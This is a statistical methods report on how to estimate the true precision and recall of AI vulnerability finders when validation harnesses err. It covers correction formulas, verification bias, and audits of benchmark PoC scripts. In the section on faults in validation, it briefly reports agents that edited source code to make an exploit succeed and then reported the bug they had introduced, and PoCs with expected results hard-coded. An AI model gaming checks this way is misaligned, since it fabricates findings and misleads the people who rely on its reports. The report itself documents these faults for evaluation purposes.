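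A rejection is weaker evidence that a finding is false when the harness has low sensitivity. In the running example, where sensitivity was 0.80, a rejection lowered the chance that a finding was real from 70% to 34%. Suppose the same harness is used on a type of flaw that it triggers only 30% of the time. It would then reject 490 of the 700 real findings and 270 of the 300 false ones. A rejected finding would still have a 64% chance of being real, only slightly below the original 70%.

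Harnesses therefore need a third verdict, "unresolved", for tests that don't settle the question. Iranmanesh and colleagues, who use exploits to test patches, record each run as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. Timeouts and failed builds count as inconclusive, because otherwise a broken harness could be mistaken for a successful patch. A harness should mark a finding "rejected" only on positive evidence, such as a run in which the hostile input reached the suspected code and the code handled it safely. Patch2Vuln recommends recording whether the test reached the suspected function at all.

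Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a harness that treats a finding without a working PoC as fake, although it also has a "needs repro" category for plausible findings that someone must reproduce by hand. Its agents can request whatever they lack to finish a task, such as a virtual machine running a different operating system, and the task runs again once a person supplies it. The agents made 25,472 such requests across 128 code repositories. Counting every finding without a PoC as a false positive would therefore blame the finder for missing equipment. Cloudflare does not report a false-negative rate.

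Counting unresolved cases differently can change a headline figure. MOSAIC-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI coding agents introduce vulnerabilities, has a third outcome, "broken", for code that won't build or start. For Gemini 3 Flash, the benchmark's exploits succeeded in 131 cases and failed in 55, and another 13 cases were broken. The success rate is 70% if the broken cases are excluded and 66% if they count as failures.

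If a report publishes the numbers of confirmed, unreproduced and unresolved findings, readers can calculate the possible range for the share that are real. Korda and Evron's exploit tests confirmed 144 of 190 findings, failed to reproduce 13 and left 33 unresolved. If the confirmations and failures were all correct verdicts, between 76% and 93% of the findings were real. If the 13 failures are also treated as unresolved, the upper limit rises to 100%.

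### Chen's audit of validation scripts

In August 2026, Chen (*From Runnable to Verifiable*, 2026) audited the harnesses in 102 cases, all from one benchmark that Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino built with a language model. Each case names a published vulnerability and includes a script that builds the vulnerable software and attacks it. Before running any of the scripts, Chen wrote down the effect each attack should have if it worked.

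Chen ran all 102 cases and then applied two further tests to cases that gave a signal, such as a crash or a success message:

- Patched counterfactual: Chen reran the PoC on the repaired software, where the signal should vanish. This gave a verdict in 30 cases, and the signal persisted in 20 of them.
- Negative control: Chen replaced the attack with harmless input, which should give no signal. Of 19 controls, nine passed, seven still gave the signal and three gave no usable answer.

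Chen then compared the scripts' own verdicts with the patched counterfactual:

| Script's verdict | Signal vanished on patched build | Signal persisted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Not triggered | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Sensitivity was 60% (6 of 10), with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 83%. Specificity was 45% (9 of 20), with an interval of 26% to 66%. Youden's J was therefore 0.05, so the scripts' verdicts carried almost no information. The signal was specific to the vulnerability in 35% of the cases the scripts marked as triggered and 31% of the rest. With so few cases, J could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4.

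Chen describes three recurring faults. Some scripts simulated the vulnerability, for instance by passing an invalid value straight to an internal function, which would crash any version of the software. Others mistook intended behaviour for an attack, such as a program deliberately stopping when it meets an error. Still others wrongly rejected real attacks that had worked, because they checked for a different sign of success, such as a file that the attack never created.

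Other projects have seen similar faults. Agarwal reports a PoC that was meant to detect a leak in an encryption library but detected its own calculation, and *PoC-Gym* (2026) found PoCs with the expected result written into them. Cloudflare found that agents would edit the source code to make an exploit work and then report the bug they had created, so it now runs every PoC against an untouched copy of the code.

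Chen also found that 58 of the 102 scripts contained a different CVE identifier from the one on their folder. Some of these scripts tested a different vulnerability from the one they were supposed to reproduce.

### Problems with the audit's own yardstick

The patched counterfactual is also a fallible harness. Some of Chen's "patched" builds contained no fix because they used old operating systems that no longer received updates. A signal specific to the vulnerability would persist in those builds, so the audit would wrongly class it as unspecific. If three of the 11 false positives were really correct confirmations, J would rise from 0.05 to 0.22, but if the error affected three of the nine true negatives instead, J would fall to about −0.19.

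Chen's other tests often gave different results from the patched counterfactual. In fourteen cases, the patched build and the negative control both gave a clear result, and those results conflicted in five. In three of the five, the signal depended on the hostile input but persisted after the patch, as one would expect if the fix were missing or incomplete. Of the ten signals that vanished on the patched build, only five matched the effect Chen had written down in advance. Just two cases in the audit passed all three tests.

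The matrix also leaves out cases with no signal, so neither sensitivity nor specificity describes the full set of 102. Some of the omitted cases may have been working attacks that the script missed, and counting them would lower sensitivity. Others were probably broken PoCs that the script correctly did not confirm, and counting them would raise specificity.

Every case also concerns a vulnerability that exists. Chen tested whether the script had reproduced it, so a "false positive" here is a false reproduction. A harness for new findings with the same fault could confirm a vulnerability that doesn't exist, but its false positive rate might be quite different. The audit is good evidence that a harness can be nearly useless while appearing to work, but it doesn't provide error rates to use for other harnesses.

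### The MOSAIC-Bench audit

A second audit had a much better result. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) gives coding agents 199 sequences of three ordinary-looking programming tasks that together create a vulnerability. A fixed PoC then attacks the finished software, and the harness reports the software as vulnerable or secure. The researchers took 100 "vulnerable" verdicts, 20 from each of the five most common types of weakness, and reran each PoC by hand on a fresh copy of the software. They checked whether the attack achieved its effect, such as gaining extra privileges, and confirmed all 100 verdicts.

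If a random sample of 100 confirmed cases contains no errors, the share of all confirmed cases that are false is at most about 3% with 95% confidence, because a 3% share would produce an error-free sample about 5% of the time. In Chen's audit, that share was 65% (11 of 17). The sample does not limit the rate at which the harness confirms false cases, because that rate also depends on how many false cases the harness was given.

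The true limit is probably somewhat higher than 3%. Two of the five weakness types have only nine task sequences each, so the 20 verdicts from each must repeat some PoCs on different agents' code. The sample can contain at most 65 different PoCs, and zero errors in 65 gives a limit of about 4.5%. The audit did not cover the other 26 weakness types.

*SmartPoC* (2025) found similar accuracy in a different field, smart contracts. It confirmed flaws using checks made while the exploit ran, and experts upheld more than 98% of those confirmations.

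Differences in how the harnesses were built probably explain much of the gap between the two audits. Steinberg and Gal kept a task sequence only if its PoC failed after the first and second tasks and succeeded after the third, which works much like a patched counterfactual. They also discarded PoCs that worked only intermittently. Of about 400 candidates, 199 remained. Most of the scripts in Chen's audit had never been checked against the specific effect of the vulnerability they named.

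Steinberg and Gal did not audit any "secure" verdicts, so their harness's sensitivity is unknown. They argue that false rejections are limited because every PoC works on a reference version of the vulnerable code. But an agent may write the same flaw differently, for example at a different URL, and a PoC written for the reference version could then miss it.

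## Correcting measured precision when the harness's error rates are known

In the running example, the harness confirmed 590 of 1,000 findings, so apparent precision was 59%, although 70% of the findings were real. An evaluator who knows how often the harness rejects real findings and confirms false ones can calculate the true precision from the apparent precision.

### From apparent to true precision

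Let P be the finder's precision, a the apparent precision, and Se and Sp the harness's sensitivity and specificity. A share P of the findings is real, and the harness confirms a fraction Se of those. The rest are false, and it wrongly confirms a fraction 1 − Sp of them. So:

a = P × Se + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms in P gives:

a = (1 − Sp) + P × (Se + Sp − 1)

The last bracket is Youden's J. If every finding were false, the harness in the example would still confirm 10% of them, and each extra percentage point of precision adds 0.70 points to that. Solving for P gives the correction:

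P = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the example, this is (0.59 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.49 / 0.70 = 0.70.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), for doctors who wanted to know how common a disease was and had only the results of a fallible test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. They also show which way the uncorrected figure errs. It is too high when true precision is below a crossing point, and too low above it:

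crossing point = (1 − Sp) / ((1 − Sp) + (1 − Se))

For the example harness, the crossing point is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The model with 70% precision is above that, so it looks worse than it is. The much weaker model described earlier had 10 real findings in 1,000, but the harness confirmed 107, so the model's apparent precision was more than ten times the true figure.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies the correction to a detector of vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. On 200 skills with known status, the detector had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. Correcting for these error rates changed the estimated share of vulnerable skills only from 26.1% to 26.5%. This small change is better explained by the detector's crossing point of 25%, near which false positives and false negatives nearly cancel, than by its high specificity, which is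 the paper's explanation. If 70% of the skills had been vulnerable, the same detector would have flagged only about 59%.

### Trying other error rates

Evaluators rarely know the error rates exactly, so it is worth trying several. All the estimates below start from the same 59%.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 70% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 65% |
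| 0.90 | 0.90 | 61% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 98% |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 109% |

The harness's sensitivity matters more than its specificity here because most of the findings are real. Specificity matters more with a weak finder, whose findings are mostly false. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) shows the same pattern in simulations of disease surveys.

The last row is impossible because a harness with a sensitivity of 0.55 would confirm 55% of findings on average even if all of them were real, and this one confirmed 59%. With 1,000 findings, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so at least one of the assumed rates must be wrong. For any harness with a positive J, the expected apparent precision lies between 1 − Sp and Se. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) recommends that sensitivity analyses drop combinations of Se and Sp that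 put the measured precision outside these limits.

An evaluator who rounds 109% down to 100% discards this warning. Wrong rates can also give a plausible answer. The row that gives 98% is badly wrong too, but the error can't be detected from the arithmetic.

The limits are useful even when nobody has measured the harness's error rates. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the Anthropic findings they reviewed. If the firms' verdicts are better than chance, they must confirm roughly 94% or more of real findings. Their specificity is harder to estimate, but if they confirmed every real finding and half of the false ones, true precision would be 88%.

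### How uncertain the corrected figure is

Error rates usually come from a calibration set, which is a group of findings that experts have established as real or false and the harness has also checked. Suppose the set for the running example held 100 real findings, of which the harness confirmed 80, and 100 false ones, of which it rejected 90. The set doesn't need the same proportion of real to false findings as the 1,000 being scored, because the formula takes only the two error rates from it. Lee and colleagues consider this the method's main advantage over alternatives that need the proportions to match.

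With n findings to score, m1 real findings in the calibration set and m0 false ones, they give the variance of the estimate as:

Var(P) = [ a(1 − a)/n + (1 − P)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + P² × Se(1 − Se)/m1 ] / J²

The first term is the chance variation in how many of the n findings the harness confirms. The second comes from measuring specificity on a sample of m0 false findings, and is smaller when few of the n findings are false. The third comes from measuring sensitivity on a sample of true findings, and is smaller when few of the n findings are true. Dividing by J² increases all three terms.

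| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 findings | 0.59 × 0.41 / 1,000 | 0.00024 |
| Specificity, from 100 false findings | 0.09 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 100 | 0.00008 |
| Sensitivity, from 100 real findings | 0.49 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 100 | 0.00078 |
| Sum | | 0.00111 |

The standard error is the square root of 0.00111, divided by 0.70, or 4.8 percentage points. This gives a 95% margin of about 9 points either way. More than two thirds of the variance comes from the sensitivity estimate. Scoring a million findings instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin only from 9 points to 8.

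An interval built directly on this variance is unreliable in small samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval, which relies on a normal approximation, performs poorly. Lee and colleagues therefore adjust it. Before calculating a 95% interval, they add about two confirmed and two rejected findings to the set being scored, and one correct and one incorrect verdict to each half of the calibration set. They also shift the interval's centre slightly and cut off any part below 0 or above 1. For the running example, the interval is 61% to 80%.

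An evaluator who ignored the harness's errors would report a narrow interval of 56% to 62%, which excludes the true precision of 70%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true value, while their corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

The adjustment also handles calibration sets in which the harness made no errors. If the harness confirmed all 100 real findings, the unadjusted formula would set its sensitivity to exactly 1 and add nothing for uncertainty in that estimate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) handles this case with a Bayesian calculation that treats both error rates as uncertain even when no errors have been observed. In its comparison of two test conditions for a language model, the corrected difference could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points, so the result did not show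 which condition scored higher.

A small calibration set can make the corrected estimate too imprecise to be useful, even when J is high. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate study estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, so J was 0.91. The corrected prevalence was 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 points, so any value from zero to nearly 10% was plausible. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the specificity, which the separate study had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

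### When correction is not worth it

Correction replaces a systematic error with a random one, which can be just as large or larger. In the running example, the uncorrected figure is 11 points too low. With only about 15 real and 15 false findings in the calibration set, the corrected figure would have a standard error of about 11 points, so it would be no more accurate on average.

The experts who label a calibration set could instead estimate precision directly by reviewing a random sample of findings. Reviewing 200 of the 1,000 would give a margin of about 6 points, compared with 9 for the correction based on 200 labels. Lee and colleagues work out when each approach does better, assuming that the automated verdicts are free and unlimited. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, correction can do better only when J is above about 0.71 and precision is not too close to 0% or 100%. They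 tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for correction to do better than direct human labelling.

The correction is therefore most useful when someone has already measured the harness and the evaluator wants to score new findings without more expert work. (How best to divide a limited number of expert reviews is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

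### A harness with J near zero

The margins below come from the unadjusted formula, assuming a true precision of 70%, 1,000 findings, and a calibration set of 100 real and 100 false findings.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | ±5 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | ±9 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | ±14 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.30 | ±26 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | ±80 |
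| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.05 | ±159 |

The last row uses the error rates that Chen measured for one benchmark's validation scripts. A harness with those rates would confirm 55% of the findings from a model that was always wrong and 60% from a model that was always right. The correction therefore multiplies any sampling error in the apparent precision by 20. To reach a margin of error of 10 points, an evaluator would need more than 21,000 real and 21,000 false findings in the calibration set, even if the harness had judged unlimited findings from the model. Reviewing about 80 randomly chosen findings by hand would achieve the same margin.

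Chen's sample was also too small to establish that J was above zero. The formula divides by zero when J is zero. It still works in principle when J is negative, as Edwards and colleagues point out, because a test that is reliably wrong is informative. But an evaluator who doesn't know the sign of J can't tell whether more confirmations mean more real findings or fewer.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the effect on real data. Two language models, with estimated J values of 0.09 and 0.18, graded another model's answers to biology questions. The corrected intervals for the graded model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. A method called PPI++ performed better because it starts from the human-labelled answers and gives the judge's verdicts less weight as the judge gets worse. For a judge this poor, Fiedler still advises weakening the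 claim rather than looking for a better estimator.

### When the mix of flaws changes

The correction is valid only if the harness's error rates are the same on the findings being scored as on the calibration set. This is often doubtful for vulnerability harnesses.

Take a harness that confirms 95% of real memory flaws and 30% of real logic flaws. If 80% of the real findings in the calibration set are memory flaws, its measured sensitivity is:

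0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82

A new model finds more logic flaws, and memory flaws make up only 40% of its real findings. The sensitivity is now:

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.56

The harness has not changed. If the new model's precision is 70% and specificity is still 0.90, the harness will confirm 42% of its findings. An evaluator who corrects that 42% using the old sensitivity of 0.82 will report a precision of 45%. The new model would appear much less accurate only because it now finds flaws that the harness often fails to confirm.

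Results from Korda and Evron suggest that such differences are common. Their exploit tests confirmed 16 of 18 path-traversal findings (in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder), 10 of 17 findings of cross-site scripting and similar content injection, and 2 of 6 denial-of-service findings. These confirmation rates don't measure sensitivity, because nobody established how many findings of each type were real. The model may have been wrong more often about denial of service, but sensitivity probably differs too, since it would be lower for flaws that depend on exact timing.

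A language-model judge's J also varies by subject. One of Fiedler's judges had a J of 0.40 when grading a model's answers in mathematics and 0.09 when grading the same model in biology. Its J also depended on which model had written the answers, which causes problems when several models share one calibration, as the later section on capability scores discusses.

Calibration sets assembled for convenience carry a similar risk. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on content moderation, warns that if some items are harder to label than others, error rates from a convenience sample will bias the correction. Well-known CVEs are convenient for calibrating a harness because their status is settled and working exploits are easy to find. They are probably also easier to confirm than a model's new findings, which would make the measured sensitivity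 too high and the corrected precision too low.

One remedy is to estimate the error rates separately for each group, correct each group's measured precision and then combine the results (Lee et al.; Edwards et al.). Suppose the new model makes 1,000 findings, 400 about memory and 600 about logic, with a precision of 70% in each group.

| Type of flaw | Findings | Confirmed | Sensitivity | J | Corrected precision |
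|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 400 | 278 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Logic | 600 | 144 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 70% |

The bias is gone, but the low J for logic flaws makes the estimate imprecise. With 100 real and 100 false findings of each type for calibration, the margin of error is about 7 points for memory flaws, 37 points for logic flaws, and 22 points for all 1,000 findings together. The estimate with its 22-point margin fairly describes what the harness can establish about this model, unlike the 45% from the pooled correction.

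The evaluator must also be able to assign findings to groups without knowing whether they are real, for example by using the type of flaw named in the report. Calibration must treat findings with an unresolved verdict the same way as scoring does. If the evaluator counts them as not confirmed when scoring the finder, they must also count as not confirmed in the calibration.

### A check that confirms nothing

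In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Because the apparent defect rate is zero, the numerator of the correction formula is Sp − 1, which is zero or negative. For any positive J, the corrected rate therefore can't be above zero, although the reviewers' findings show that the true rate is.

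This happened because the gate was not connected to the language model that assessed quality. It failed a conversation only if the agent hung or broke a fixed rule. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate still passed every one.

Missing permission checks don't cause crashes, so a sanitizer run on 200 reports of them may confirm none, whether all 200 are real or all are false. The evaluator learns nothing about precision from this result and should report the findings as unresolved rather than as 0% confirmed.

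Low sensitivity is nearly as much of a problem when the check does flag some cases. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a check flagged 10% of cases and caught about a fifth of the real defects, the true defect rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the check's exact sensitivity and on its specificity, which they had not measured.

### Scoring a finder's recall against a fallible harness

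Measuring an index test's sensitivity and specificity requires results for both sick and healthy patients. Here, that means the finder and the harness must both label every function in a benchmark as vulnerable or safe. A fuzzer or a reviewing model can label every function, but a harness that only replays the finder's PoCs cannot, because it has no PoC to replay for functions the finder labeled safe.

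Suppose 400 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable. The finder reports 80% of the vulnerable functions and 10% of the safe ones. The harness again has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and the finder and harness err independently.

| | Harness confirms | Harness rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder reports a vulnerability | 262 | 118 | 380 |
| Finder reports none | 118 | 502 | 620 |
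| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

If the evaluator treats the harness as perfect, recall is 262/380, or 69%, and the finder's specificity is 502/620, or 81%. Both are too low because the evaluator counts the harness's mistakes as the finder's.

Gart and Buck proposed a correction in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues proposed another in 1981. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, show that the two are algebraically the same. They amount to using the Rogan–Gladen formula twice, once for the functions the finder reported and once for all functions:

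- Vulnerable among those reported: (262 − 380 × 0.10) / 0.70 = 320
- Vulnerable in total: (380 − 1,000 × 0.10) / 0.70 = 400

Recall is 320/400, or 80%, which is correct. Applying the same steps to the safe functions gives a specificity of 90%. The finder's precision is 320/380, or 84%.

Brenner's 1996 correction weights the harness's verdicts by its error rates instead of solving for the true values. In this example, it gives a recall of 60% and a specificity of 75%, both further from the truth than the uncorrected figures. As Umemneku Chikere and colleagues state the formula, it in effect applies the harness's errors a second time.

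In their simulations, too, the Staquet method was close to the truth at most levels of prevalence when the two tests erred independently, while Brenner's did worse than no correction. For a cell test for precancerous changes, scored against an imperfect biopsy, the Staquet method raised estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%, while Brenner's lowered it to 50%. A doctor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the test's value depending on which method was used.

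The Staquet method broke down when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the condition. At a prevalence of 1%, the denominator in a few simulated samples was so close to zero that the average estimated sensitivity was in the trillions. In real data on tooth decay, dentists' visual inspection had found early decay in 92% of teeth, but earlier studies had estimated its sensitivity at only 80%. The estimated prevalence was 120%, the same kind of contradiction as the 109% above. Usually far fewer than 10% of functions are vulnerable, so an evaluator who applies this method to a whole codebase should expect such results.

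### Errors that the finder and harness share

The Staquet method also fails when the finder and harness tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because both rely on the same language model. With the same 1,000 functions and four error rates, the harness might confirm 36 of the finder's 60 false reports and 276 of its 320 real ones, compared with six and 256 if their errors were independent. The harness's overall rates would stay at 0.80 and 0.90 if it confirmed correspondingly fewer of the functions that the finder passed over.

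The method now gives the finder a recall of 98% and a specificity of 102%. An evaluator would notice that a specificity above 100% is impossible, but a milder overlap could inflate both figures while leaving them below 100%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues likewise found that every correction they tested performed poorly once the errors were clearly correlated.

Precision is easier to correct than recall because it concerns only the functions that the finder reported. The harness confirmed 312 of those 380 reports, an apparent precision of 82%. Correcting this with the harness's overall error rates gives an impossible 103%. But if experts calibrate the harness on a random sample of this finder's own reports, they will measure a sensitivity of about 0.86 and a specificity of about 0.40, and the formula will give the correct 84%. However, J is only 0.26 on those reports, compared with 0.70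 across all the functions, so the evaluator needs a much larger calibration set.

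## When only some findings are checked

The corrections in the previous section assume that the harness has judged every finding or function. But most of them often go unchecked because expert time is scarce. If the checked cases differ from the unchecked ones, accuracy figures based only on the checked cases will be wrong, even when every check gives the right answer. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

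### Partial and differential verification

In partial verification, some cases never get the reference standard. For example, doctors confirm coronary artery disease with an angiogram, but they rarely order one after a normal heart scan. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a study in which 14,273 patients had a SPECT heart scan but only 1,853 of them also had an angiogram. According to Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the scan had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 13% before correction, and 65% and 67% after. The uncorrected sensitivity was far too high because most patients whose disease the scan had missed never had an angiogram. The uncorrected specificity was far too low because healthy patients with normal scans were also missing from the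 data.

In differential verification, every case is checked, but not all by the same method. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had an angiogram. The researchers followed the other 74 for a year and saw no sign of a clot. Among the 57 patients who had an angiogram, the scan was right in 91%. Counting the other 74 as healthy raises this to 96%. Follow-up is the weaker check, since a small clot may dissolve without causing symptoms.

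An evaluator creates the same problem by having experts review only the findings that a harness confirms and assuming that its rejections are correct. In the running example, the experts would correctly sort the 590 confirmed findings into 560 real and 30 false. The evaluator would then count all 410 rejected findings as false, although 140 of them are real. The finder's precision would appear to be 56% instead of 70%. The harness's sensitivity would appear to be 100% instead of 80%, and its specificity 93% instead of 90%.

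Verification bias is common in medicine. Broemeling cites one review that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, and another that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major journals. Most methods for dealing with it address partial verification. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) found 48 methods for cases with no reference result and only three for differential verification. Those three are more complicated because they must also allow for errors in the weaker check.

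### The Begg–Greenes correction

Recall, unlike precision, depends on the functions that the finder passed over.

Suppose a model examines 10,000 functions and flags 500 as vulnerable. Experts check all 500 and find that 400 are. They also check a random 475 of the 9,500 unflagged functions and find 10 vulnerabilities. Assume for now that the experts make no mistakes.

| | Functions | Checked | Vulnerable among those checked | Estimated vulnerable in total |
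|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 475 | 10 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 975 | 410 | 600 |

Among the checked functions alone, recall is 400/410, or 98%. This is too high because the experts checked every flagged function but only one in 20 of the others. The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, scales the counts from each group up to the group's full size. The experts found 10 vulnerable functions among the 475 unflagged ones they checked, which implies about 200 among all 9,500. The corrected recall is 400/600, or 67%.

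In general, let N₁ be the number of flagged functions and v₁ the share of the checked ones that are vulnerable. Let N₀ and v₀ be the same quantities for unflagged functions. Then:

recall = (N₁ × v₁) / (N₁ × v₁ + N₀ × v₀)

The same scaling raises the model's specificity from 82% (465/565) to 99% (9,300/9,400). Its precision is 80% with or without the correction.

Partial verification leaves some summary measures unchanged, so they can't be used to detect it. The diagnostic odds ratio is the product of the two counts of correct results divided by the product of the two counts of errors. For the checked functions it is (400 × 465) / (100 × 10), or 186. For the corrected totals it is (400 × 9,300) / (100 × 200), which is also 186, because scaling up the unflagged functions multiplies one correct count and one error count by 20. This probably explains why two reviews of medical studies, which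 used the ratio to measure the effect of design faults, found that partial verification made almost no difference. Pavlou and colleagues, who report this puzzling result, suggest that the opposite effects of partial verification on sensitivity and specificity cancelled out.

### Why the corrected figure is unstable

The corrected recall of 67% depends heavily on the 10 vulnerabilities found in the random sample of unflagged functions, because each one represents 20 vulnerabilities among all unflagged functions. The corrected recall would be 80% if the sample had contained five vulnerabilities and 57% if it had contained 15. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 81%, and doubling the sample to 950 functions would narrow it only to about 56% to 77%.

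If the experts had found no missed vulnerabilities, the formula would give a recall of 100%. But a sample of 475 could easily contain none even if the model had missed 60, which would make its recall 87%.

Small errors by the experts also affect the recall estimate more than the precision estimate. If they wrongly judged 2% of the safe functions to be vulnerable, they would report about 19 missed vulnerabilities in the sample instead of 10, and the corrected recall would fall from 67% to 51%.

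Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the disease. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher test score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the true value in this simulation was 0.750. About 10% of the patients received the reference standard, with the probability rising from 0.6% for the lowest tenth of test scores to 34% for the highest.

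They then selected patients for checking five times from the same data, using the same probabilities, and corrected the AUC each time. The corrected AUC ranged from 0.550, barely better than chance, to 0.852. The selections differed in only a few important patients, the zero to four in each who had the disease despite a below-average score. Over 2,000 simulated studies, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, close to the true value, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

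Checking more patients did not always help. The intervals contained the true value 93% of the time when Cronin and Vickers spread the 10% of patients they checked more evenly across test scores, but only 67% of the time when they checked 60% of patients and almost nobody in the lowest-scoring 30%. An evaluator who wants a better estimate of recall should similarly make extra checks on functions that the model did not flag.

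A published accuracy estimate can depend on a single patient. In one study of a test for human papillomavirus, 122 of 435 participants had the reference examination, which found no disease in anyone who had tested negative. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but Cronin and Vickers calculated that one missed case would have reduced it to 70%. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, would not have revealed this, because resampling data with no missed cases can't produce one.

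### The missing-at-random premise

The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that the unverified cases are "missing at random". This means that once the finder's result is known, the decision to check a case does not depend on the truth. Broemeling writes it as an equation, which for functions becomes:

P(checked, given flag and truth) = P(checked, given flag)

Random selection makes this true by design. It may be false when people choose what to check. In the SPECT study, only 97 of the 6,745 patients with normal scans had an angiogram, and 32 of those 97 had the disease. Doctors probably had other reasons, such as symptoms, to suspect disease in the patients they chose for angiograms. If so, the disease was rarer among the patients without angiograms, and a correction based on the scan result alone would overestimate how many cases the scan had missed.

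Security experts choosing which functions to read would probably also start with the suspicious ones. Suppose they prefer unflagged functions that handle input from outside the program, and choose at random within each group:

| Unflagged functions | Number | Checked | Vulnerable among those checked | Estimated vulnerable in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle outside input | 1,900 | 380 | 24 | 120 |
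| Do not | 7,600 | 95 | 1 | 80 |

An evaluator who ignored the grouping would scale up the 25 vulnerabilities found in 475 functions to an estimated 500 missed vulnerabilities, and report a recall of 44%. Scaling up each group separately gives 200 missed vulnerabilities and the correct recall of 67%. The method works only if the evaluator has recorded what guided the experts' choice. It can also be imprecise. Here, one of the 25 vulnerabilities represents 80, and finding a second in the same group would have lowered the estimated recall to 59%.

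### Bounds without the premise

Even if the evaluator doesn't know how the experts chose which functions to check, the data limit how high or low the accuracy could be. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of scans for appendicitis in which 63 of 589 patients had no reference result. The researchers calculated the scans' accuracy twice, first as if all 63 had appendicitis and then as if none did.

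In the function example, the experts left 9,025 unflagged functions unchecked. Recall is 98% if none of those is vulnerable and 4% (400/9,435) if all of them are. This range is too wide to be useful, but a modest assumption narrows it. If the unchecked functions are between half and twice as likely to be vulnerable as the checked ones, recall is between 51% and 79%. The evaluator should state that assumption with the result, since readers may reasonably prefer a different one.

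### Anthropic's disclosure programme

Project Glasswing involves partial verification on a much larger scale. Claude models search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic publishes a count of the findings at each stage. On November 2, 2026, the figures were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
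| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before any triage. Six firms review candidates for Anthropic. They try to reproduce each problem, decide whether the bug is real, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. They confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, which gives the 94.2% true positive rate.

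The firms have not reviewed the other 31,590 candidates, or 83% of the total. If none of these is real, precision over all candidates is 6,009/37,966, or 16%. If all of them are real, it is 37,599/37,966, or 99%. Both limits take the firms' verdicts as correct. The true figure depends mainly on the unreviewed candidates:

| Share of unreviewed candidates that are real | Precision over all candidates |
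|---|---|
| 94% | 94% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 20% | 32% |

The 94.2% may not apply to all candidates, because the firms did not review a random sample. Anthropic says the programme gives priority to findings of critical and high severity, which could bias the figure in either direction. Serious findings may come with stronger evidence, such as a working exploit, which would make the reviewed candidates more likely to be valid than the rest. But Claude tends to rate severity too high, so a mistaken finding may look serious and reach reviewers early.

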